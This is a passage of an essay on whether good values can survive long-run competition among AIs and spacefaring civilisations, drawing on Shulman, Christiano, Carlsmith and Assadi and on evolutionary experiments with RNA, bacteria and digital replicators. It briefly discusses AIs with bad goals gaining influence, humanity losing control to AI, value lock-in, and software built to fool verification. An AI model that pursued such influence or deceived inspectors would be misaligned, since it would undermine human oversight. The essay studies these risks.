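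A head start can make up for a penalty. With a penalty of one part in a trillion, the Locusts would be less than two days ahead after five billion years of travel, so the Eudaimonians could cancel the disadvantage by launching two days earlier. With a penalty of 1%, they would need a head start of about 50 million years.

The argument depends on the limit on distance. In an endless universe, even the smallest penalty would eventually leave the slower civilisation surrounded by Locusts, who would hold everything beyond its ball. Shulman points out that our universe is expanding and that distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so probes from here can reach only those within a few billion light-years. This limits the time for selection among the colonists. He also expects very little mutation, because computers can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors.

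The Eudaimonians could also be slower if they were less willing to burn resources for speed. In Hanson's model, colonists at the front burn resources to go a little faster, and Shulman accepts that Locusts might dismantle whole clusters of galaxies to do this. He expects the Eudaimonians to do the same at first, as long as it increases the total resources they can eventually turn into good lives. If burning one galaxy would gain them two others, they should burn it. They would stop as the universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the last places they reached.

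One reader agreed with Shulman but thought the plan required a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reply was that patience may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human being. A third commenter asked who would pay to create happiness billions of light-years away, when simple replicators would be easier to build and the sponsors would not profit from the happiness. Shulman answered that launching the first probes would take a huge effort, and that few people would rally behind a plan to create Locusts.

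### Copying a competitor's strategy

Christiano later defended a more general version of this idea, the strategy-stealing assumption. He assumes that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. By influence he means flexible influence, such as money or computers, which its owners can later use for any purpose.

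The name comes from a proof about games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow the same strategy. If the strategy required the square she had already marked, she could play anywhere else. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

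The contest for the future is much less tidy, and Christiano has listed many ways in which the assumption could fail. But suppose it holds, people with humane values own 90% of the world's wealth, paperclip makers own 10%, and everyone reinvests everything at the same rate. After a thousand years, the shares are still 90% and 10%. Competition has not favoured either side, and what the future contains depends on who owned what at the start. A world that began with many different groups could stay varied, with each group using its share as it liked, but it would be valuable only to the extent that the groups wanted valuable things.

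The festival-goers who fell behind by growing at 2% instead of 3% could have kept up by waiting 1,000 years before holding any festivals, and would then have had half of everything to spend on them. But thirty or forty generations would have lived without festivals, and the last of those generations might no longer have wanted them.

Wei Dai doubted that people could copy a superintelligence's strategy. If an AI follows its user's wishes, it may repeat the user's mistakes, particularly if the user thinks only about the short term. If it ignores those wishes whenever it knows better, the user loses control of it. Christiano replied that he meant the wishes the user would have after reflection. An instruction such as "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" leaves the AI free to use any plan it can find. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to badly designed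 AIs because it seemed a good idea at the time. Such people would lose their share of the future even if good values had no inherent disadvantage.

### Races that nobody wants, and rivals who want them

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He assumes that human workers can't, at least once machines do almost everything better and more cheaply. But he distinguishes workers from the values that direct their work. Parents can keep their children safe by hiring a security guard, even if they are bad at fighting. Similarly, AIs could earn money and win wars on behalf of people who are very bad at both.

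Even if engineers had also learned to give AIs whatever values they chose, good values might still lose. Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two problems that could cause this, negative-sum competition and failures of strategy-stealing, and that Alexander does so in his essay on Moloch.

Negative-sum competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. Suppose two countries each spend 40% of their income on weapons and would be just as safe if both spent 10%. Both would sign a treaty limiting spending to 10% if each could trust the other to comply. The race to burn up the cosmos is another example if the colonists all want to use the galaxies for something. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about these cases, because nobody wants the waste for its own sake and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

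Agreements to limit competition don't help against competitors that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as they can. Carlsmith, like Shulman, calls such competitors locusts. Suppose that burning a galaxy makes the next wave of ships 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would welcome an agreement that nobody burns galaxies. Locusts would refuse because they like burning galaxies. Strategy-stealing fails too, since anyone who copied the locusts exactly would have no galaxies left to enjoy.

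Carlsmith admits that the example is a little unfair. He chose the rival's values himself, and it would be surprising if no conceivable values had an advantage over ours. Real competitors may never be so extreme. He does think competition pushes gradually in that direction, because an agent may do better if it starts to value power for its own sake. But as with intelligence in Land's argument, an agent can pursue power just as hard as a means to other ends. The locust therefore gains an advantage only when other agents would rather spend some of their resources than use them to grow.

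The damage locusts could do depends on whether the first to arrive in a region can hold it. One reader of the talk thought it about 80% likely that defenders would have the advantage in space, so leaving the locusts alone might lose only about 20% of the future's value. An attacker would have to send forces over enormous distances, while the defender could protect itself with a small part of what it had. But the same reader added that the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge incoming weapons, and a civilisation that had to do without them would give up a lot to stay safe.

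Even a perfect shield against invaders might not keep a civilisation safe. The reader also put the chance at about 40% that an advanced civilisation could trigger something like vacuum decay, a conjectured collapse of empty space into a different state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If so, a small group could destroy a region it could not conquer, so each civilisation would have to care what its neighbours were doing.

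### Other handicaps

Locusts are only Carlsmith's simplest example. Good agents may also refuse to lie, steal or break promises. An agent that gained 1% from each of a hundred lies would end up about 2.7 times as rich as an honest one, unless others found out and stopped dealing with it. The winning strategy might also be terrible in itself. If a group could win by making billions of minds suffer, a rival that copied its strategy would have to do the same. Carlsmith thinks we can learn little about all the political systems that could ever exist from the success of liberal democracies, which people sometimes find comforting, because it covers only a century or so.

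Good agents may also have people to look after. Biological humans need air, food and mild temperatures, and an enemy can threaten to take these away. Protecting ten billion people would be a serious burden for a civilisation with one planet but trivial for one with a thousand galaxies. This handicap therefore matters mostly at the beginning, unless an enemy can use the humans as hostages.

Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, whether or not they are better. Careless agents may also have an advantage. Suppose one civilisation spends a century thinking about what it wants before it launches any probes, and another launches immediately. The careless civilisation is then a hundred light-years ahead, a far larger lead than the Locusts gained from a trillionth more speed. It will have the stars even if it later regrets what it did with them.

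The most general objection to strategy-stealing concerns value drift, gradual changes in what a mind or its successors want. One essayist argues that an agent that insists on successors with exactly its own values has to design them cautiously and check them thoroughly, while an agent that doesn't much care what its successors want, as long as they are powerful, can experiment freely. There is some historical support for this. Countries often lost control of colonies they founded, but some of those colonies became very influential and carried on part of the parent country's culture. And the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to stop their citizens from changing their minds.

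The size of this advantage depends on how long minds can keep improving. Suppose each redesign makes a mind 10% more productive. A reckless mind redesigns itself every 12 months, and a careful one every 13 because it spends a month on checks. If there are 200 useful redesigns to find, the reckless mind finishes after 200 years, when it is more than four times as productive as the careful one. The careful mind finishes about 17 years later and is then equally productive. The checks make the careful mind lose permanently only if the reckless one can use its temporary lead to secure a lasting win.

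The essayist expects competition to favour some middle level of stability in values, because an agent whose successors share none of its values has not really passed anything on. The essay puts the chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely at more than 30%. That would be as bad for a paperclip maximiser as for anyone who hopes to preserve human values unchanged, since the maximiser has to guard its goal just as carefully. The winners might be more like an alien species than a machine with a single fixed goal. The essayist guesses that a future controlled by such beings would be about a tenth as good as one controlled by humans, and suggests that people try to make the first of them beings whose success we would welcome.

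### How bad is a world of locusts?

Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" because it makes the creatures sound like mindless pests. Something that wants to consume as much of the universe as possible has to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit its rivals. It would probably keep learning as long as learning helped it grow.

Unrestricted competition might produce something like an ecosystem, in which new strategies keep appearing, rather than a universe full of paperclips, which people dislike partly because every part of it is the same. Carlsmith is less hopeful about other good things, such as beauty and kindness. Some people say that a gazelle is beautiful because it is fit for its purpose, but missiles are too, and he doesn't find them particularly beautiful. Locusts might cooperate when it benefited them, but this would give them no reason to be kind to the weak. It is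 an open question whether they would feel anything.

Carlsmith suggests that people's views of a locust world might resemble their views of nature today. Some people look at a forest and see beauty, and others see animals starving and eating one another. He thinks a world of unlimited competition is likely enough to be very bad that we should not simply let it happen, and that the best futures probably require restraining competition a good deal.

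### What it would take to stop the race

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton that controls evolution. It could tax ruthless types and also decide who may create new minds, so that such types never appear. Both methods use resources, which a singleton can spare because it has no rivals to keep up with.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers whether anything less would be enough. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. The historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of farmland could feed more people, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history,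 but Assadi doubts that it was a mistake, because no one was in a position to decide for humanity.

Any of three conditions might allow people to choose this time:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread.
- Independent states or groups could coordinate well enough to do the same by agreement.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors.

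If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi gives no numbers. Someone who gave each condition an even chance would get ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident of each condition in turn. The true probability could be higher than the product, because a world government might let competition run its course. It could also be lower, because the calculation assumes that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first.

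**World government.** No state has ever ruled the whole world, but the largest unit of organisation has tended to grow, from cells to animals to societies, and from bands of foragers to empires. Assadi thinks a world government could grow out of existing international bodies or an unexpected ideology. In the year 600, someone wondering which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and the rise of Islam would have surprised them.

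Conquest is another possibility. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's economic output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. The 95% figure is rather generous, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same growth from 15% would give a country about three-quarters of world output. Even 95% might not be enough to conquer countries with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's income but far more than a twentieth of its political influence.

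**Coordination.** In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey found a way to share their waters without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Every day each fisher moved along one spot, so everyone got a turn at the best ones over the season. The fishers themselves watched for cheats.

States find this harder because they often can't bind themselves to agreements. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could split the territory 60–40 and avoid the war. But the stronger country would then be stronger still, and nothing would stop it from demanding the rest. One proposed solution is for both countries to deposit large sums that they forfeit if they break the agreement. Another is for them to jointly build robots to enforce it.

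Jointly built machines are only as trustworthy as the inspection they receive. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software that seemed to check honestly whether objects were nuclear weapons but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could classify an object with very little nuclear material as a weapon, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some people expect advanced AIs to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because AIs that resemble today's neural networks might understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains.

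**Defence.** Before farmers had good ships, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could live as they liked, because nobody could reach them. Space might eventually provide similar isolation, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. A society that kept pace with its competitors until then could safely spend the rest of time on whatever it valued, which is close to Shulman's plan. This isolation would be the most favourable setting for variety, since no isolated society could impose its way of life on another, but it would also prevent outsiders from rescuing the victims of a cruel one.

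Some people regard an evolutionary future as a catastrophe even if everyone survives. Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently deprives the future of most of the value it could have had. Assadi argues that this is plausible if the best possible future is far better than a good one, because there is no reason to expect fitness and goodness always to go together. By this standard, even a world of reasonably happy traders might have lost most of its potential value.

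### Making a choice last

Ending the competition also requires keeping it from restarting. A world government that lasted a million years and then broke up into rival states would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that remains for life on Earth. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a world government would need to keep its risk of collapse to about seven in ten billion each year, which no human institution has come close to doing.

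Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could make lock-in possible, so that some values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. Assadi gives several reasons to take the idea seriously. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI need not age. It can keep detailed records of what its founders wanted, respond intelligently to threats to those records, and return to an earlier version of itself if its values have drifted.

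Digital copying is very reliable. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of an instruction, each with a one in a million chance of corruption in a given year, and repairs any copy that disagrees with the other two. If the errors are independent, the chance that two copies fail in the same year is about three in a trillion. Adding more copies could make the chance of failure arbitrarily small.

But error correction preserves only the words of an instruction. A machine told to "protect human beings" would still have to decide whether uploads count as human beings, much as a paperclip maximiser has to decide what counts as a paperclip. A machine that stopped learning might avoid such questions but cope badly with surprises.

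Early choices could have lasting effects even if nobody managed to lock in everything. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill defended this broader possibility, which he calls persistent path-dependence. The essayist who expects competition to continue also believes in it, because competitors adapt mostly to one another. People drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others, and each custom is stable once everyone follows it. Animals likewise still carry features their ancestors acquired hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. The future could therefore preserve something of ours even if nobody can predict what.

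### The dangers of control

A power that could stop the competition could also do great harm. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a worldwide totalitarian state would be more stable than past dictatorships, since it would have no neighbours to set a better example or overtake it. Stagnation might even keep it safe, since a government can more easily "avoid all change" than work out which changes threaten it.

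Hanson expects a world government to decay. He argues that firms, legal systems and software age, as bodies do. In a competitive world this does limited damage, because younger firms and states replace the old ones. A world government would have no younger rival, so its performance could keep getting worse. Caplan fears a bad government that lasts, but if Hanson is right, even a good one may not stay good. If the decay ended in collapse, competition would start again, perhaps with worse competitors than before. A world government might slow its decay by letting cities, firms or AIs compete under its rules, but it would then have to keep any of them from outgrowing it.

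Control could also make the world uniform. Carlsmith compares the rulers of such a world to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. To keep locusts from arising, the authorities would have to decide which new minds were too ambitious. They might well forbid anything unfamiliar as a precaution. The result could be a peaceful world with no experiments, no discoveries and only one culture.

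A member of Carlsmith's audience proposed a narrower rule that would let people have any values they like, as long as nobody creates locusts. This would leave room for a varied world, and Carlsmith agreed that it would help if only a few kinds of values turned out to be dangerous. Someone would still have to check each of the other handicaps. Enforcement might also be intrusive, because a ban on creating certain minds would require inspecting the computers that might run them.

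Assadi questions whether any of this would work. The people most worried about value erosion tend to believe that competition shapes history and that leaders have little control over it. If they are right about the past, they should not be too confident that leaders can control it now. A push for world government could also create the tyranny that Caplan describes without preventing value erosion, so Assadi thinks promoting coordination may be more promising.

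A civilisation that had ended its own competition might still meet another that had not. Carlsmith accepts that it could then lose or have to join an arms race. He thinks the most likely reason we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare, in which case there may be none within reach. Finnveden points out that if there are others within reach, the whole problem would return whenever civilisations from different planets met.

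Some kinds of restraint would lose us little if the nearest aliens were far away. Suppose they live a billion light-years away and start to expand when we do. If our rules slowed our ships by 1%, the two fronts would meet about 497 million light-years from here instead of 500 million. The same slowdown that was ruinous against a neighbour ten light-years away would lose us almost nothing. But if our rules had also held back our weapons or our science, we might not be able to keep what we had reached.

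Rebels from home would be a more immediate problem. As Hanson told Dai, colonists who get ahead are very hard to catch, and their descendants could restart the competition wherever they settled. People who want to end the competition would therefore need to agree on the rules, and be able to enforce them, before the first ship leaves.

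## Whether selection leaves one winner or many kinds

If nobody ends the competition, selection will continue to act on the remaining competitors. People who fear this usually expect one kind of competitor to take over. Millidge cites the diversity of plankton as evidence against this, and Carlsmith allows that even a world of locusts might resemble an ecosystem. Biologists have argued about the same question for decades on a much smaller scale, and selection has left a single kind in some of their experiments and several kinds in others.

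### One equation, two outcomes

The replicator equation describes how selection changes the make-up of a population. If *x* is a type's share of the population, *f* is its fitness and *F* is the average fitness of the whole population, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *F*).

A type's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. The average also moves as the shares change.

Take two types with constant fitness, one of them 1% fitter than the other. For the fitter type, the equation becomes

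d*x*/d*t* = 0.01*x*(1 − *x*),

and the ratio between the two types grows by about 1% a generation. If the fitter type starts at one in a million, the ratio has to grow a million-fold before the two are level. This takes ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.01, or about 1,400 generations. For most of that time almost nothing seems to happen, and after 900 generations the fitter type is still below 1% of the population. But 1,400 generations after the two draw level, the other type is down to one in a million.

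Luck matters when a type is very rare. In a seminar on the physics of evolution, Benjamin Good used a version of this equation with extra terms for mutation and chance. If that version is right, a single mutant with a 1% advantage in a population of a million has about a 98% chance of leaving no lasting descendants. The same mutation may have to arise dozens of times before it spreads.

The outcome is different in the hawk-dove game, a simple model of animals competing for food. Getting the food adds 2 to an animal's score and an injury subtracts 4. Doves never fight. Two hawks fight until one gets the food and the other is injured, so each scores (2 − 4) ÷ 2 = −1 on average.

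| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A hawk gets** | −1 | 2 |
| **A dove gets** | 0 | 1 |

(These payoffs are changes to a normal number of offspring, so −1 means one fewer.)

If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk gets 2 − 3*p* on average and a dove gets 1 − *p*. The equation for the hawks' share is then

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

Hawks increase when they are less than half of the population and decrease when they are more than half. The population therefore settles at half hawks and half doves, and neither type can eliminate the other.

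Fitness in this game depends on how common each type is, but two types last only if each does better than the other when it is rare. The grabbers in the earlier example took over because they did better than the sharers whatever the mix.

Animals at the hawk-dove balance do worse than they would in a population of doves, averaging half a point each instead of one. The balance also doesn't require two kinds of animal. If every animal were identical and chose at random whether to fight, the behaviour would be just as mixed.

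### The plankton puzzle

According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that compete for the same limited resource cannot both maintain stable populations. Suppose one alga needs at least 3 units of phosphate per litre to maintain its population and another needs only 2. The second keeps growing until it has reduced the phosphate to 2, and the first dies out. If nitrogen is also scarce and the first alga needs less of it than the second, both may survive. But in a steady, well-mixed environment, there should be no more species than scarce resources.

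In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out that plankton seem to break this rule. A small volume of water can contain dozens of species, which all need light and much the same few nutrients. He called this the "paradox of the plankton". His main answer was that conditions change before any species can displace the others. If algae divide once a day, a species with a 1% advantage needs nearly four years to grow from a millionth of the population to half, but summer lasts only a few months.

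But changing seasons may only slow the winner down. A species that gains 1% a day on its rival for half the year and loses 0.9% a day for the other half still gains overall each year, and would go from one in a million to half of the population in about 76 years. For the seasons to preserve both species, a rare one needs some way to get through its bad periods without losing everything, for instance as spores on the lake bed.

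Ecologists have proposed several other solutions:

- The water is less uniform than it looks. Light fades with depth, and nutrients are patchy.
- Viruses and grazing animals do most harm to whichever species is most common, which leaves room for the others.
- Some species are better at filling newly empty water, and others at holding it.
- In some mathematical models with three or more scarce resources, the populations rise and fall for ever without settling down, and more species survive than the simple rule allows.

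Several of the proposed solutions are probably true at once. Millidge describes the ocean as having practically no niches, but some of these solutions imply that it has many. Plankton therefore show that fierce competition can leave many kinds, but not that it would do so among AIs. That depends on whether AIs would have anything like viruses, seasons or patches of nutrients.

### RNA with and without an enzyme of its own

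An experiment with RNA came close to the bleakest version of the argument. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman took RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and put it in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small drop to a fresh tube, and repeated this more than 70 times. They gradually cut the copying time to 5 minutes, so that the molecules that were copied fastest had the best chance of reaching the next tube.

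The RNA lost the ability to produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length and was being copied 15 times as fast. Its shorter length alone would make copying about six times as fast, and the enzyme also added nucleotides about 2.6 times as fast. The RNA still had to contain the sequences that the enzyme recognises, so random fragments of the original could not have done the same.

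The warning in *Technology will destroy human nature* draws on this RNA experiment. The essay says the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220, but the researchers' own figures are less extreme. A later paper, *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969), reports that 550 of the original 3,600 bases remained.

Their paper also shows that copying can speed up without further shrinking. Levisohn and Spiegelman repeated the procedure with too little of one of RNA's four building blocks. After 50 transfers in all, they had a variant that doubled in 1.16 minutes under these conditions, while an earlier one took 1.81. The faster variant was no shorter and contained no less of the scarce building block. They obtained another variant by adding a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, this variant doubled in 2.0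 minutes and its predecessor in 4.1.

Different environments produced different winners, but a mixture of environments would not necessarily have kept them all. Varied conditions preserve variety only if being better in one environment makes a type worse in another. The variant selected when one building block was scarce also copied faster than the earlier variant when nothing was scarce, and when any of the other three building blocks ran low. The resistant variant copied just as fast as its predecessor when the chemical was absent. If the researchers had put the old and new variants together, the new ones would probably have won almost everywhere.

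More than fifty years later, researchers in Tokyo ran a similar experiment, except that the RNA had to supply the main part of its own copying enzyme. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, started with RNA that contained the gene for this part of the Qβ enzyme, and provided the machinery that turned the gene into protein. They kept the RNA in tiny water droplets in oil. Every five hours they diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them hard, so that droplets merged and split. They continued for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours.

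In Spiegelman's tube, an RNA molecule that lost its enzyme gene became a better competitor. In the droplets, the same loss produced a parasite, which could copy itself only with an enzyme made by another molecule. A droplet that contains only parasites makes no copies, which probably helped keep parasites from taking over.

By the end of the experiment, a single kind of RNA had become five lineages, three hosts and two parasites. Their numbers rose and fell sharply for much of that time, and some lineages almost disappeared before recovering, but over about the last 50 rounds they coexisted fairly steadily. One host made an enzyme that copied all five lineages. One parasite depended entirely on that host, and the other could use the enzyme of any of the three hosts.

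Mizuuchi and colleagues also tested whether the lineages depended on one another. When they put a representative of each into fresh droplets, one host died out and the other four lineages lasted at least 22 rounds. They then removed members one at a time in a simulation. Without the unselective parasite, one of the two remaining hosts tended to outcompete the other, which the selective parasite still slowed down. This could leave only one of the four lineages, because the selective parasite died out with its host.

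They confirmed only one of these removals in the laboratory, because the missing RNA soon reappeared in the other three. Two further runs also diversified, but they started from material taken about a third of the way through the first run. Simulations in *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* provide some support. In them, one or two hosts with a parasite persisted under a wider range of conditions than two or three hosts without one.

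### Bacteria in flasks, mice and patches

Exclusion ought to be likely among bacteria in a flask with one main food. In 1988, Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* in identical flasks, where the supply of glucose limits their growth. The populations have since passed 60,000 generations. For *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (2017), Good, McDonald and colleagues sequenced the DNA of all twelve at 500-generation intervals.

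Researchers noticed by accident, from a difference in colony size, that one population had split into two types. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* reports that the two types lasted for thousands of generations while both continued to evolve. The large-colony type grows faster on glucose, the main food in the flask at the start. The small-colony type does better on a second food source, the substances the large-colony type excretes, particularly acetate.

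*Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* describes rival branches that have coexisted for more than 10,000 generations in some of the twelve populations. These branches are very unlikely to have been equally fit by chance. Over 10,000 generations, a constant advantage of just 0.2% would multiply the ratio between two branches by e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is roughly the number of bacteria in one of Lenski's flasks. New mutations were also spreading in each branch and would have broken any accidental tie. Something must have helped whichever branch was losing, and in at least one population researchers have shown that a branch gains an advantage when it is rare.

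Not every population did this, though all lived under the same conditions. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* describes similarly unpredictable evolution in *E. coli* that invaded the guts of several mice. In some mice, the invaders split into types that lived differently and coexisted for more than 6,000 generations. In others, one successful mutant after another spread through the invading population, which also picked up genes from other strains. The lasting split occurred in mice with no *E. coli* of their own. Perhaps a resident strain already occupies the niches into which the invaders would otherwise diversify.

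Bacteria can also coexist because no type beats all the others. In *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (2002), Kerr, Riley and colleagues studied three strains of *E. coli*. One makes a toxin that kills the second, sensitive strain but not the third, resistant one. The sensitive strain grows faster than the resistant strain because resistance interferes with feeding. The resistant strain grows faster than the toxin-maker because making the toxin slows growth.

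This preserves variety only if the bacteria interact mostly with their neighbours. According to the summary in *The diversity game* (Toma, 2002), when they interacted over larger distances, the community quickly lost its diversity and the resistant strain won. This happens because the toxin-maker kills off the sensitive strain everywhere, leaving nothing that can outgrow the resistant strain. If contact is local, the sensitive strain can die out in one patch but survive in another, then later spread into patches that the resistant strain has taken over. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial communities, adds that toxin-makers do better when contact is local, since they get the space they clear instead of sharing it with everyone.

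*Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) describes a computer model in which the three types coexist, chasing one another in spiral waves, as long as individuals don't move too much. Above a critical level of movement, the waves grow too large for the available space and one type takes over.

Bacteria spreading into empty territory are a closer comparison with the settlement of space. Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014), in *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, adjusted how fast three strains of this kind grew, then let them spread into new territory. Whether all three survived depended on the conditions. Physical space can therefore protect variety, but plenty of it doesn't guarantee that variety will survive.

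### Programs that compete for memory

Artificial-life researchers have tried to get the same effects from computer programs. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a shared computer memory in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Before long, a mutant of 45 instructions appeared that could not copy itself on its own but could run its neighbours' copying code. Hosts that resisted these parasites appeared next, and later programs that exploited the parasites. Ray also found a program that could copy itself with only 22 instructions.

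Tierra's programs thus shrank, as Spiegelman's RNA had, and parasites evolved among them, as in the Tokyo droplets. A reader of *Technology will destroy human nature* fairly objected to treating such shrinkage as a warning, because Tierra's programs had nothing to do except reproduce, so no value could be lost. In Tierra's successor, Avida, programs received extra processor time for solving logic problems, and they evolved fairly complicated ways of solving them.

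Tierra stopped producing much that was new after a while, though, and most artificial-life systems have done the same. Researchers disagree about why. The worlds may be too small, or their rules may allow only a limited number of ways to survive and reproduce, whereas each new species in nature can become food, shelter or a threat for others. Keeping several kinds is also different from continuing to produce new ones, since a world could contain the same five kinds of replicator for ever.

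Until recently, such programs changed mostly by random mutation. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the mutations instead. Their programs fight in Core War, a 1984 game in which players' programs share a memory of typically 8,000 cells and try to make each other crash. Programs commonly scatter harmful instructions around the memory, make many copies of themselves, or search for the enemy before attacking.

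Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate program against each of 294 opponents written by people. The evolved programs were specialists that together beat or tied with 96.3% of these opponents, but a typical one did so against only 27.9%. The researchers then ran a longer contest from 96 different starting points. In each round, the new program had to do well against the champions from earlier rounds of the same run.

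The later champions did better against 317 human-written programs they had not faced before. Across the 96 runs, the champions' results against each of these programs also became more alike, although their code did not. This gives some support to Kelly's idea that separate inventors will find similar solutions, but the effect was weak. The researchers could see it only by combining many runs, and if the trend kept slowing in the same way, full convergence would take an astronomical number of rounds.

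The experiment can't show whether many kinds would have coexisted, because each round kept only one champion. When programs trained against the last ten champions instead of only the latest one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%. Training against older opponents makes it harder for an old strategy to return. The champions were also worse when the researchers didn't keep a varied collection of candidates during each search, so even a search for one winner may need variety along the way.

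### Would mature competitors stay varied?

These results don't support a general law that selection ends in one winner, or that it ends in many kinds. A single winner is likely when everyone needs the same few things and one type is better at getting them everywhere. Variety can last when doing better in one setting means doing worse in another, when parasites hold back the leader, or when distance gives losing types somewhere to survive. It is hard to judge how much of this would apply to competitors with very advanced technology.

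Digital minds on rented computers could be much like Spiegelman's RNA. A program runs equally well on every copy of the same chip, and if someone else supplies the chips and electricity, anything that doesn't help a program earn its rent is a burden. If the minds also have to build power stations, make chips and guard them, they are more like the RNA that had to make its own enzyme. Some could then specialise in work that others neglect, and some could become parasites.

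Trade-offs would still exist, because a heavily shielded ship is harder to accelerate than a light one. But a bacterium has only one body, while a civilisation could store the designs for both ships and build whichever it needed. It could also use its own waste, so others might never get the kind of second food that keeps two types of bacteria alive in Lenski's flasks. Trade-offs would therefore preserve many kinds of machine more reliably than many kinds of owner, since a single lineage with one goal could own all the machines.

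Parasites seem harder to get rid of. Anything that copies instructions could copy harmful ones, and if everyone used the same software, one flaw could endanger them all. Attackers would gain most from studying the most common design, so rare designs would be safer. This kind of advantage keeps several types in existence. But very capable minds might learn to write software with no flaws that a parasite could exploit, or a dominant lineage might vary its software as a precaution without changing its goals.

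Distance would probably protect variety for longest. Even at the speed of light, a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Still, designs could travel by radio much faster than settlers could by ship, and if every colony built the best machines it heard about, the same designs would slowly spread across the galaxy. Colonies would have less reason to copy one another's values, so differences in what they wanted could outlast differences in how they did things. That would require colonies to be able to defend themselves, because distance would only delay defeat by a neighbour with a constant advantage and the power to invade.

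Mature competitors would also have foresight, which bacteria lack. The sensitive strain recovers because nothing hunts down its last survivors. A dominant civilisation could hunt down the last of a rare type if it saw that type as a future threat, and good records would help it prepare for strategies it had beaten before. It could also decide to protect rare types, as people protect some endangered animals, but the variety would then survive by choice rather than by selection.

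Many kinds of machine and many strategies seem likely to survive, but it is much less certain that many kinds of goal will. Variety in machines or strategies would not by itself make the future good. The droplets in Tokyo contained five lineages but presumably no experience, and a population of hawks and doves would be better off if all of them were doves.

Better evidence would have to come from populations in which many types evolve at once, which Kumar and colleagues suggest as a next step. The programs in such an experiment should be able to keep records, copy their rivals' methods and redesign themselves, and each lineage should start with a different goal. Researchers could then vary the number of resources, the presence of parasites and the distance over which programs interact. The most informative test would be to reduce each lineage to a tiny minority and see whether it recovers.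 If lineages with different goals kept recovering even after all of them had learned the best methods, that would be strong evidence against a single winner. But we could infer little about the long run from the variety of plankton if lineages recovered only while the programs were too simple to copy one another.

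## Whether consciousness and beauty would survive selection for efficiency

Competitors could stay varied and still lose everything people would want them to keep. Whether consciousness, beauty and play survive depends largely on whether each does something useful that nothing else can do more efficiently. Horses pulled American ploughs until tractors could do it for less. Between about 1915 and 1960, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million to 3 million.

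Something useless can also survive if it is a by-product of something useful. Blood is red because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in it, is red. The colour has no function, but it will last as long as haemoglobin does. Octopuses carry oxygen with a copper protein instead, and their blood is blue.

### What consciousness might be for

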